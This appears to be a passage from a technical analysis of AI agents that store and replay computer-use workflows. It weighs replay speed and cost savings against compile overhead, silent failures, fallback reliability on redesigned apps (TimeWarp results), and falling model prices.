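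Agents began their first runs with an empty store and solved an average of 6.6 tasks across the five rows, slightly more than either of the best second runs. On these tasks, a system with no memory would have done about as well as the best tools with memory.

Workflow-Use shows that a fallback is not enough by itself. According to Li's notes, selectors in its scripts no longer matched, and a fallback completed the runs but they earned no score.

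Li reports *p* ≈ 0.84 for the difference between Muscle-Mem and the improved PreAct, but with four repetitions each, the comparison could miss a true gap of two or three tasks in either direction. The Muscle-Mem baseline also replayed actions without checks, although Muscle-Mem lets developers attach their own to each tool. Questions about changing sales data are hard for any replay tool, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as adding a contact.

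### How many runs a stored workflow needs to pay for itself

Whether storage pays depends on the following quantities, all in the same unit, such as seconds or dollars:

- *F* is the cost of a run with fresh reasoning.
- *R* is the cost of a replay.
- *K* is the one-time cost of compiling and testing a program.
- *m* is the chance that a replay meets a mismatch and falls back, even though no update has broken the program for good.
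- *s* is the extra chance of a silent failure in a replay, compared with a fresh run.
- *D* is the damage from one silent failure.
- *n* is the number of runs between two breaking updates, including the run that creates the program.

Without storage, *n* runs cost *nF*. With storage, they cost

*F* + *K* + (*n* − 1)(*R* + *mF* + *sD*)

Storage is therefore cheaper when

(*n* − 1)[(1 − *m*)*F* − *R* − *sD*] > *K*

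The part in square brackets is the average saving per repeat. If it is zero or negative, storing the workflow never gives a net saving, however often the task recurs. The formula assumes that a fallback uses as many resources as a full fresh run, which is an overestimate for a system that continues from the half-finished screen.

In PreAct's timings, the median fresh run on AndroidWorld took 47 seconds, and compiling and testing added 76 seconds, or 162%. On OSWorld, the fresh run took 65 seconds, and compiling and testing added 141 seconds, or 217%.

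Li found that replay was 8.5 to 13 times faster than a fresh run on a different platform, WebArena. Replays there were rarely correct, so applying that speedup to the phone and desktop tasks is only an illustration. With an 8.5-fold speedup, a replay would take about 5.5 seconds on AndroidWorld and 7.6 seconds on OSWorld. The table shows how many repeats would recover the overhead at that speed if there were no silent failures.

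| Chance of a mismatch (*m*) | Repeats needed, AndroidWorld | Repeats needed, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |

With no mismatches, a program has to last three runs on AndroidWorld and four on OSWorld, including the run that created it. Using the 13-fold speed-up lowers each entry by at most one.

Li's claim that the overhead is "repaid the first time the task recurs" can't be true of time, because even an instant replay would save only 47 seconds on the first repeat, against an overhead of 76 seconds. It may be true of model fees, because the test replays the program without calling a model at each step, but the paper gives no separate fee for compiling.

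Replay is fast, so it can account for only a small part of the 76 seconds. The rest presumably went to writing the program, resetting the phone and scoring the result. An office system would have a different overhead, since it usually can't reset the application and may need a person to write the evaluator.

Rejected programs add overhead because the system has to compile and test them too. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, as the WebArena rejection rate suggests, getting one stored program would take about six attempts on average. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the programs instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test rejected 89%, which implies about nine attempts under the same assumption.

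Frequent tasks reach these thresholds easily. If site changes break scripts every two to three weeks, as they did for Browserbase's customer, a daily task can reuse each program for 14 to 21 runs. A weekly task gets two or three runs, which is roughly break-even at best, and a monthly task never recovers the overhead.

Silent failures can outweigh the time saved by replaying stored workflows. On AndroidWorld, a replay saves about 41 seconds of machine time. If a silent failure takes a person an hour to find and correct, stored workflows lose time overall once more than about one replay in 87 fails this way, even without counting overhead. An hour of a person's time is usually worth more than an hour of an agent's, so the acceptable failure rate is even lower.

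### Whether the agent copes with the new version

The formula treats a fallback as a success that costs *F*, but the agent that takes over has to operate the updated application and may also fail.

TimeWarp tests this ability directly. Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with a plain baseline version and five versions modeled on successive eras of web design. The content and the 231 tasks stay the same across versions. The encyclopedia's oldest design puts the search box at the bottom of the page and has no table of contents, a recent news design hides the search field behind an icon, and a recent shop design shows pop-up ads.

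Ishmam and Marino tested small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters because they also wanted to train them. These agents were much more sensitive to the version when they used screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across versions with screenshots that had numbered marks on the controls, compared with 20.4% to 27.8% with the page's code. An agent that takes over after an update may therefore do better with the accessibility tree or page code than with the screenshot alone.

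Training on one version made the agents worse on others, much as a stale workflow does. Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth version before training. After training on only the first version, it scored 23.0% on that version but only 9.7% on the fifth. Training on versions one to five raised its score on the unseen sixth version from 23.0% to 29.7%.

Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one version and fails in at least one other. It was 75.3% for untrained Qwen-3 4B. They attribute the flips to the change of version, but chance could explain most of them. An agent that succeeded at random at this model's average rate of 20.4% would flip on about 75% of tasks even if the six versions were identical. Running each task several times on the same version would separate the two causes.

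People succeeded on 97.1% of the tasks in every version, so the redesigns did not make the tasks impossible. But the researchers did not have people repeat every task in every version, so the human scores may be less uniform than they look.

An ordinary fallback is probably easier than these results suggest. The models are far weaker than current commercial agents, and two versions in TimeWarp can be many years of web design apart, while most updates change only a few screens. GPT-5's near-perfect score shows that a stronger model can work across all six versions when given refined plans.

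Fallback costs more when the agent is unreliable. If a fresh run succeeds with probability *a*, and the system notices each failure and tries again, a success costs *F*/*a* on average, or about 1.5 times *F* at *a* = 65%. Failed runs are often the longest, because an agent that makes no progress tends to repeat useless actions until it reaches the step limit, which was 30 in TimeWarp. Storing a run that has passed an independent check is therefore more useful when the agent is unreliable, since a replay avoids the risk of failing again. Breaking updates also cost more, because the agent may need several attempts before there is a new run to store.

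### Cheaper models

Falling model prices reduce *F*, and so the saving from each replay. According to Browserbase, a large company's monthly bill for model calls "easily hits $17,000", and caching saves one customer about $13,000 a month. That saving is close to 80% of $17,000, and 80% is the share of actions Browserbase uses in its example, so the saving may be a projection. If prices fell by 90%, caching would save that customer $1,300 a month, which would hardly pay for an engineer to maintain the cache.

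Cheaper model calls might also lead companies to run more tasks. Browserbase describes a payment company that cut its checks of merchant websites from 32 million pages a year to 8 million because the model cost too much. If prices fell by 90% and the company went back to 32 million pages, its bill would be 40% of what it is now, so a cache would still save a useful amount.

A silent failure does the same damage when model prices fall. Suppose a fresh run costs $0.50, a replay costs almost nothing, and a wrong entry costs $100 to correct. Replay then saves money as long as it causes fewer than one extra silent failure per 200 runs. If the fresh run costs $0.05, the limit is one per 2,000. As prices fall, fresh reasoning therefore becomes the better choice first for tasks where mistakes are expensive, such as payments, provided that the agent makes fewer silent errors than the replay.

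The speed argument for stored workflows depends less on price. Browserbase describes a company whose agents look up information during live phone calls and need an answer within five seconds. Faster models would help, but results from Winston and colleagues suggest a rough limit. Model calls made up 73% of the 122 seconds that Browser Use took per task, so even if those calls took no time, about 33 seconds would remain. That is nearly three times the 11.7 seconds taken by Winston and colleagues' own planner.

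In a separate test on 27 tasks, Winston and colleagues gave the same stored tools to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and called it at every step. It was about as accurate as their planner but 1.5 to 2.4 times slower.

Cheaper models also make replay safer, because a system can use stricter checks when false alarms cost little. It could also replay a ten-step workflow and then make one model call, instead of ten, to compare the result with the user's request. That check would catch a contact without a name or a report with the wrong dates, as long as the agent opens the page that shows them.
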